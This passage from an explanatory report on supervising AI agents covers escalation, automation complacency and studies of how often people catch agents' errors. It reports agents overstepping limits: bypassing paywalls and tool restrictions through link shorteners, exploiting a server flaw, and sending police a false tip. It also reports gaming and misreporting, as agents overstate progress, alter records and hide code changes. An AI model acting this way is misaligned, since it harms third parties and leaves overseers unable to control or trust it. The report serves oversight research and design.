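If nobody answers and the software holds the action, the request should go to a named deputy rather than a shared inbox, where each person can assume that someone else has dealt with it. Both the deputy and the first reviewer should know that the deputy is now responsible for the case. A waiting customer should hear when to expect an answer from a person, and the agent can send that message without deciding anything. Managers who pass reviews on to others create a different problem, discussed in "Who answers for an agent's mistakes?"

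Above all, the agent must not treat a missing answer as an obstacle to get around.

### Agents that don't stop

In practice, agents do get around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. In two of them, the agent got around a limit. It reached data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to bypass restrictions in its web-fetching tool. In the other two, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

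*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. According to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), the police say Anthropic didn't inform them for months.

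Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has identified minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is sensible because an agent with no connection to real websites can't submit a form to one, whatever it decides.

An agent can cause this kind of trouble without bad intentions. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which could have leaked it. The classifier blocked the attempt and left the decision to the user. When a company refuses an action, it should also block other routes to the same result. If a manager refuses a payment to a new account, for example, the agent should not be able to send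 the same money as a refund.

### Agents that don't report

An agent that stops still has to give an accurate account of what happened. This matters most when it stops because its instructions conflict or its confidence is low, since it may be the only one who knows there is a problem. Many developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw agents overstate their progress. Anthropic has published case studies of more serious failures, including misaligned agents altering records and hiding a code change. These case studies show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen at work.

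An agent can overstep without trying to hide it. Anthropic assessed incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, and found that the models never tried to conceal the evidence and in some cases tried to stop the task. But one model, Claude Mythos 5, still took offensive actions when researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. A supervisor could have seen what these agents were doing from a log, but could have stopped them only by reading it at the time.

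Companies can rely less on an agent's honesty by comparing its report with the system's log. If the log contains three refused calls and the report mentions none, the software can flag the difference without judging the agent's motives. This won't reveal a conflict that the agent noticed but never mentioned, because nothing in the log would look wrong.

### When several agents share the work

Escalation gets harder when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents. Anthropic notes that users then no longer see the work as a single thread of actions. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that the agents may also each leave a problem to the others.

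In their main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

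The teams' software caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases with three of the five models. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The difference was five points or less with the other two models.

Much of the gap came from what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system on real data, so they found fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. Across all five models, a single agent's software caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

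The researchers tried an escalation rule that required coding agents to take any safety concern to the manager agent, but it didn't close the gap. A likely reason is that an agent that never tests the whole system has little to escalate. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap either, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight coding agents responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with ordinary teams, though the effect was uneven for two of the models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification for the whole team was the most reliable option and raised the share by about 32 points.

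The combination also worked best in a second task, building a news recommender, but the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. All the agents were Claude models, and another model judged whether they had tested, found or fixed anything. No people took part, so the study can't show how a human supervisor would affect such a team.

Suppose an accounts department uses one agent to read invoices, another to update supplier records and a third to prepare payments. Each could follow its instructions and a forged letter could still get past all three, because none is responsible for checking why a supplier changed its bank account two days before a large payment. The company could make one agent responsible for checking the complete payment and let it stop the others. That agent would also need to report to a named employee with the authority to hold the payment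 and the time to call the supplier.

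## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

An employee who has the authority to hold a payment may still stop looking closely after six months without finding a bad one. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem in cockpits, control rooms and X-ray departments long before AI agents existed. More recently, economists have asked whether careful checking is worth the employee's effort.

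### Attention fades when little happens

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined the work that automation leaves for people who run industrial plants, which includes watching for faults. Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for faults instead, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks.

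An employee who watches an agent's activity log scroll past is in much the same position, but a permission prompt stays on screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiology, where a radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary, while the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappeared. A reviewer who approves a bad payment has usually had time to see what was wrong with it, so there must be another reason for the mistake.

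### People miss what they rarely see

One reason is that bad payments are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes how Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was sometimes absent. People missed 7% of the targets when half the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that misses reached 40% or more in other experiments with untrained people. Training doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

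Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. This would help explain why Wolfe and colleagues got no improvement when they made people answer more slowly. Extra time doesn't ensure attention, so a clerk can look at an account number for ten seconds and still miss an error in it.

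These experiments used pictures, so the percentages may not carry over to reading payment requests. If they did, and 500 of 1,000 changes to supplier records were bad, a reviewer who missed 7% of the bad ones would let 35 through. If only 10 were bad, a reviewer who missed 30% would let 3 through. The company is better off with the more reliable agent, even though its reviewer has become much worse at catching mistakes. The danger is that the company still assumes the reviewer catches 93% of them and gives the agent more authority on that basis.

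### Other work and steady performance

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

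After about 20 minutes, people using a system that performed consistently caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose performance varied. Consistent performance seems to give people little reason to keep checking.

When participants had nothing to do except monitor, the effect disappeared and they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This suggests that complacency depends heavily on what else a person has to do. A clerk who reviews an agent's payments between phone calls is more like the participants who were also flying the plane. The sessions lasted only about as long as Mackworth's limit, so the result doesn't show that someone could monitor an agent all day.

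### Following the aid instead of the instruments

Automation bias can persist even when the correct information is on the same screen. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did simulated flight tasks. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but their gauges and map were always right.

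The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught the mistakes by checking the gauges or map.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who measured only average accuracy would see an improvement and might never learn that people had become worse at handling the aid's failures.

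In a second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, though only the pilot could respond to events and the co-pilot also had arithmetic to do. Across the whole experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions from the automated aid. Having a second person made no significant difference. Neither did telling people they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one.

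*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), a study of crews, tested whether training people about automation bias reduces their mistakes. People who had this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

This supports the earlier advice that a second approver should check something new. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, which may explain part of the result. A second approver with no other work might do better, but Wolfe and colleagues also found no benefit when two people searched together for rare targets.

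### Warnings that usually mean nothing

People also respond less to a warning after seeing it many times without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Habituation differs from the effect of rarity because the software has flagged the problem, but the person has learned to ignore its warnings.

A good alarm can produce this result if real problems are rare enough. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to supplier records is fraudulent, and software flags every fraud but also 3% of the legitimate changes. The clerk will see about 30 false warnings for each real fraud. Dismissing a warning will be right about 97% of the time, so the clerk will learn to dismiss warnings faster each week.

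Permission prompts have the same problem, only worse, because many of them appear even when no software has flagged a problem. Requiring people to do something at each prompt may not help much. Bainbridge noted that plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Mitchell and colleagues connect approval fatigue to the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People mostly use fast thinking for routine decisions, and they don't easily switch to slow thinking in the middle of a task. A clerk who has approved 40 harmless requests won't look more carefully at the next one unless it looks different.

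### What these effects have in common

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought much of this research together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. For instance, a clerk who no longer looks at purchase orders will miss an invoice that the agent forgot to query, and will also accept one that the agent wrongly marked as a match. Both errors happen because the clerk didn't look, although the first looks like inattention and the second like misplaced trust.

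They also found both problems in beginners and experts. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The crew experiment is consistent with this, since people who had learned about the bias still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

### Losing the skill to take over

Attention can recover after a break. Bainbridge's best-known argument concerns something slower: automation removes the practice that people need when it fails.

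An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Such skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring automation may have become inexperienced again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the work takes more skill than usual.

People more easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. A clerk who matched invoices for ten years may remember that one supplier always bills twice in December, but someone who joined after an AI agent took over the work has had no reason to learn this.

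Taking over also requires knowing what is going on at that moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in to take over from an agent halfway through a task rarely has that much time to catch up.

Bainbridge ended this argument with a practical irony: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses a similar idea in a formula. An employee's skill holds steady if the employee works through at least this share of cases:

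**h = γ / (φ · π + γ)**

Here π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ is how quickly the employee learns from working through those failures, and γ is how quickly skill fades without practice. When φ is ten times γ, the employee has to work through a third of all cases if the AI fails in 20% of them, but 91% if it fails in 1%, because rarer failures offer less practice.

The formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also covers the case where checking a correct answer teaches something. Required practice then still rises with reliability, unless a correct answer teaches exactly as much as a failure, but the rise can be very small. If a correct answer teaches half as much, the shares in the example become 14% and 17%. The argument therefore depends on how much people learn from ordinary checking, and clicking "approve" probably teaches them less than redoing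 the match would.

Evidence from real workplaces is still thin. A 2025 observational study of Polish clinics examined colonoscopies done without AI, and experienced doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of them after the clinics began using AI than before. We would expect this drop if Bainbridge is right, but the study was not randomized, and changes in patients or workload may explain some of it.

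*The Institutional Window* mentions a 2023 experiment in which correct ratings by inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The readers had an AI suggestion in front of them as they judged, so the experiment shows how a suggestion can mislead people. People cite results like this as evidence of skill loss, but the experiment did not measure what readers forget over months of using AI. Mitchell and colleagues raise a separate concern that learners may never acquire the skills they need to supervise an agent.

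### When checking doesn't pay

In the explanations so far, a missed error is a lapse. An employee might also stop checking because checking is a poor use of effort.

Suppose a clerk values the effort of checking one action at €2, and a check always reveals an error if there is one. A clerk who cares only about money will check if the reward for catching an error, multiplied by the chance of finding one, is at least €2. If the agent makes one error in 100 actions, the reward has to be at least €200. If it makes one in 10,000, the reward has to be at least €20,000. If checks reveal only half the errors, both amounts double.

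This reward still costs the company an average of only €2 per check, because it rarely has to pay. But a clerk who checks 50 actions a day would wait about 200 working days for one payment. The company would also have to verify each catch, and staff would have a strong reason to plant errors.

Paying for correct results is far more expensive, because nearly all of the agent's results are correct without a check and the company pays for those too. At one error in 10,000, a check raises the chance of a correct result by only 0.01 percentage points. To make a check worth €2 to the clerk, the company would have to pay €20,000 for every correct result.

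Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a person and an AI together might produce the best result, but a rational company could still delay using the AI, run it without oversight or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The cost of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*.

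Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. The cost also grows without limit under more elaborate rules based only on correct results, but the proven minimum is much lower. If the worker is indifferent to risk, that minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it doubles when the error rate falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while 1/p grows a hundredfold. The proof doesn't show that any company could find a scheme that costs so little. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors instead (see "What helps reviewers catch more?").

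The €20,000 in the example is also the loss above which checking benefits the company. If an undetected error costs the company €100,000, each check saves it €10 on average, well above the €2 of effort. But the clerk doesn't bear that loss and, without a reward, has little reason to make the effort.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. In the default example, success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, and the worker succeeds in 75% of attempts to redo a failed task. Suppose the AI fails 5% of the time. Leaving aside the effort of redoing the work, a check that catches every failure is then worth 0.05 × 0.75 × 14 = 0.53 units to the worker and 0.98 to the employer. If checking takes effort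 equivalent to 0.7 units, the worker will skip it even though the employer would want it done.

In Huang and colleagues' model, nobody is biased or mistaken about the AI. They found that at certain thresholds, a tiny difference in checking ability moves a worker from careful delegation to none at all, or to delegation without checking, so two clerks of almost equal skill could supervise the same agent in opposite ways. AI can make people who are good at checking more valuable, while others become less valuable because they delegate too much.

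*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar jump as the AI improves. In one version of its model, people make a full effort until the AI's reliability reaches (β − γ)/β, where β is what effort can add and γ is what it costs. If effort can add 10 units and costs 2, people cut back once the AI is right 80% of the time. If real employees behave like this, checking might hold steady for months and then suddenly collapse after an update that made the agent more reliable.

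These models assume that people calculate whether checking is worth the effort, but professional pride or fear of blame could keep someone checking long after it isn't. Incentives also can't explain everything in the experiments, since Mackworth's limit applies even to highly motivated people. A tired clerk who is paid more may open every invoice and still miss the wrong account number.

### When checking less is the right choice

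The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a system rarely fails, the best strategy is to check it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy will still miss some failures.

The €40 customer refunds discussed earlier are an example, because reviewing one costs far more than it saves. Eventually a bad refund will get through, and an investigator may call the clerk careless for not checking it. To show that the clerk was complacent, the investigator would have to know how often the clerk checked refunds and how often checking was worthwhile.

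This objection applies to experiments that only count missed failures, including the one by Parasuraman and colleagues, though their design partly addresses it. Some people in the group whose system had constant reliability were given a consistently poor one, so they had good reason to check it often. Yet the group as a whole still did worse than the people whose system's reliability kept changing.

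The student experiments in Skitka's report provide a better answer. The aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time. Students afterwards estimated only 82%, yet they had followed most of its wrong instructions. They also didn't use the attention they saved for anything measurable. They steered no better than students without the aid and reported making just as much effort.

This looks more like wasted attention than a sensible way to save effort. But the students lost nothing when they missed an event, so the experiment can't show how much checking would have been best.

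The objection is most useful to a company before anything goes wrong. If the company has worked out that every €40,000 payment to a new account warrants a check, skipping one is a failure even if the payment was sound. A clerk who lets a misfiled invoice through has done nothing wrong if the error costs less than the time needed to find it.

### Do agents wear out their supervisors?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents damages the abilities it requires. They attribute much of this damage to how developers design agents, judging them mostly by speed, accuracy and the amount of work completed, and treating oversight as a separate matter.

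By one account, the user has to pursue a goal and judge the safety of each step at the same time. The information needed to judge safety is scattered across the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests. They gradually lose track of the work, and then they lose the skill to judge it.

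Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever comes with a fluent explanation, training will favour fluent explanations and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next reviewer even less likely to look closely. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to overlook. Some evidence supports parts of this loop, but Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a risk and have not measured it.

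Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also cite brain recordings that show reduced connectivity while people use language models. This suggests that people think less at the time, but doesn't show that they lose the ability afterwards. Usage data can't show whether experienced Claude Code users, who approve less and interrupt more, are adapting well or have given up on reading prompts.

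Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs will help but won't solve the problem. A reviewer needs attention to use an explanation, and a wrong explanation can mislead them. A better screen also can't make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. This seems right, and it fits the crew experiment, where the word "Verify" on the display made no difference.

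The last objection is that better alignment will make oversight obsolete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. Flexible agents will also keep making mistakes in situations nobody foresaw, and training them on people's preferences passes on those people's weaknesses.

The reply works against the claim that nobody will need to check agents, but less well against the more modest claim that better agents can make up for worse checking. In the earlier example, the reviewer missed 35 bad changes from the unreliable agent and only 3 from the reliable one. Whether the company gains depends on what it lets the agent do next. If each bad change to the records redirects one payment, and payments are limited to €1,000, the 35 missed changes could cost the company up to €35,000. If the company then raises the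 limit to €40,000 because mistakes have become rare, the 3 missed changes could cost it up to €120,000.

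## How often do people catch an agent's mistakes?

In recent experiments, people caught between about 14% and 76% of the bad actions or wrong results that researchers showed them. The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran an experiment before making auto mode, an automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

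The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

The 97% approval rate in ordinary use does not measure how often people approve a bad action. In this test, every tester saw a bad action, and 86% approved it.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode had allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

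| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had needed approval from both a person and auto mode, 943 would have been stopped, only 6 more than auto mode stopped alone. People caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup. But someone who sees only a few doubtful cases a day might do better than someone who has to answer every prompt.

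Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who click quickly may also get through more prompts. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands they saw early on.

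These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify changing its default. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. It also gives no false-refusal rate for the experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Evidence from real use, covered in "Can automated review replace approval prompts?", is more informative about false refusals.

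The testers also had little to lose, since a command that deletes a test database does no real harm. Developers working on their own projects would have more reason to look closely and would know better which commands belonged there. On the other hand, the testers may have been more careful than developers at work, because people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and because the testers answered prompts for one session rather than for months.

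The rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower. But even if they caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of them.

### Faulty code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people review finished work. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden fault. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent before handing in the result.

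They fixed the silent fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result, or 39%.

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants rarely relied on the automatic check alone. They usually checked something else as well, but often not the thing that was wrong:

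| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Participant checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| A test exposed the fault, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Participant found the fault with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
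| Participant fixed the fault another way | 2 |

Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. This can work only if the person understands what the tests cover. If a reviewer only needs to refuse faulty work, the four faults that participants recognised but did not repair also count as catches, and the rate rises to 45%.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the fault, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore learns little about whether the work is good by asking reviewers if they are sure.

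Time was more closely related to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. But participants who found a fault also had to fix it, so some of the extra time is a result of finding it. Those who caught one fault and missed the other also tended to say they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught, but that too may be partly a result of finding the fault.

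Programming skill was associated with fixing more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the invoice agent, this suggests choosing a reviewer who knows accounts over one who has used many agents.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent faults, compared with 10 of 36 before. Their checks became better targeted and they more often understood the results, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant, after failing a task, also suspected "there might be a trap in the questions", and people seldom get such a hint in ordinary work.

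A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that people relax as soon as automation seems to work again. However, the second group had only six people, the tasks differed in difficulty, and across the whole study participants did about equally well whether the silent fault came before or after the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

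### Browsing, email and documents

People did better in Yan's simulated day of email, travel and shopping, where those who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the unwanted ones. They refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, and about two-thirds refused to let the agent read private messages or buy a lounge pass. But most approved an unrequested call to the airport. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the unwanted actions.

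They also let through 94% of the actions the tasks required, so they weren't just refusing a lot. They took about eight seconds per action. But the unwanted actions in Yan's study were fairly easy to judge from a plain description. For example, it was obvious that nobody had asked for a lounge pass.

Reviewing an agent's research is harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got to the right answer.

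In the second study, participants judged results the agent had already produced and recognised between 39% and 65% of the wrong ones, depending on how the screen summarised the work. In the third, half the results were wrong, and participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong results (54%) on each of two screens, a count inferred from the published figures. They typically took about four minutes per result, and many redid the task themselves in the browser, which several said they wouldn't bother to do in everyday life.

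Participants who accepted a wrong result often said they did so because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A clerk could make the same mistake after seeing that the agent opened the invoice, found an order and compared the totals. Those are the right steps, but the agent could still have used the wrong order.

Websites can also use manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or false claims of scarcity, to trick an agent and its supervisor. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested such designs by having 22 people do eight tasks themselves and supervise recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. They usually did better when supervising than when working alone. For instance, they avoided 80% of the harmful default settings when supervising, compared with 33% alone.

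Much of the supervisors' success in avoiding the traps was due to the agent. In an earlier test, Operator had avoided the trap by itself on 11 of the 16 websites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors avoided the trap 91% to 100% of the time on those 11 websites, but only 25% to 82% of the time on the five where the agent had asked. They did worst when a site misled users into thinking they had to register. They also reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone, and several had looked only at what the agent selected.

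Good presentation can also hide flaws in a document. Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems* describes an experiment in which 903 office workers reviewed a draft proposal with two fundamental flaws. Those who saw an AI-polished version were less likely to spot them. Atlassian sells teamwork software, but the result fits the browsing studies, in which plausible work also made people less vigilant.

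People also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a scientific paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports an experiment in which managers checked a document about as closely overall whether they were told it came from a person or from AI. The section "Who answers for an agent's mistakes?" covers an exception.

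### Measurements from real work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. A field experiment at Alibaba comes closest to measuring how often people inside a company catch an agent's mistakes.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a different team from the one that collected the 695 incidents, studied 647 of Alibaba's customer service workers in August 2024. Of these, 302 supervised an agent that answered standardised questions while they handled other customers themselves. The 11,069 chats that the agent handled ended in one of four ways:

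| What happened in the chat | Chats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor took over without a prompt from the software | 1,362 | 12.3% |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 4,879 | 44.1% |
| Software flagged a frustrated or doubtful customer | 954 | 8.6% |
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 35.0% |

The 12.3% isn't a catch rate, because nobody independently established which chats needed a person, and the software may have flagged some before the supervisor had a fair chance to notice. But supervisors were probably late in many of the 954 chats with unhappy customers, where frustration had often been building for some time.

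Customers in those 954 chats, where help came late, were six percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem than customers in similar chats that people handled from the start. When supervisors stepped in on their own initiative, customers were about three points less likely to come back, although chance could explain that difference. The chats also differed in more than timing, because a customer who is already angry may be harder to help at any point.

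The supervisors served real customers but didn't have much incentive to watch the agent. Alibaba paid them for the number of these chats they handled, while their pay for more complicated chats also depended on quality. Workers in the experiment had about three chats open at once on average. Both the pay and the multitasking resemble conditions in which people stop checking.

People can find errors that automatic tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a smaller system, a personal assistant built from AI agents. The system had more than 4,000 automatic tests, yet a person looking at its output found roughly 70% of the failures. In one failure, the software saved an error message by mistake, and a language model turned it into a convincing report about a crisis at an AI company.

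The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 70% is a share of the failures that somebody eventually found, so it excludes any that nobody found. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who caught errors in a laboratory. The scientist there made valuable catches, such as noticing that measurements were still 0.05 mm apart although the settings allowed steps of 0.01 mm. But this count has the same problem, because it leaves out whatever both the scientist and the agents missed.

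### Comparing the studies

The table also includes one experiment on approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). The section "What helps reviewers catch more?" describes it further.

| Study | Task | Participants | How common errors were | Stakes | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answer a coding agent's permission prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous prompt per session | Test environment, no real damage | 13.6% |
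| Dissanayake and colleagues | Check and correct an agent's code | 36 people who knew Python | A third silently faulty, a third visibly | Laboratory tasks | 39% of silent faults fixed |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Judge a browsing agent's results | 12 technology employees | Two-thirds wrong | Imagined tasks | 39% to 65% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The same | 12 other employees | Half wrong | Imagined tasks | 54% |
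| Yan | Approve email, travel and shopping actions | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 actions unwanted | Imaginary money and messages | 60% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* | Approve an agent's requests | 80 volunteers | Half unsafe | Unpaid study | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | Supervise a recorded browsing agent | 22 people | One trap per website | Fictional personal data | 25% to 82% where the agent had needed an answer |
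| Wang and colleagues | Supervise customer service chats | 302 Alibaba workers | Unknown | Real customers and pay | Unknown |

Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than they are likely to be at work. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and Anthropic's testers, who saw the fewest errors, also caught the smallest share. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the Python study missed most of the silent faults even though two-thirds of the code was faulty.

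The kind of error seems to matter at least as much. In the Python study, participants fixed 75% of the silent faults in the billing task and 8% in another task. This gap within one study is wider than the gap between 13.6% and 76% across the experiments. An average catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Participants also had different tasks. Yan's only had to approve or refuse, and those in the later browsing studies only had to decide whether a result was correct. The Python programmers had to finish a piece of work as well as checking for mistakes. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation well when they had nothing else to do, so employees who review an agent between other tasks might catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

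The studies also differed in what counted as a catch, and some catches were easier than others. The Python study required a repair, Anthropic's required a refusal, and the browsing studies required only the right answer to a question.

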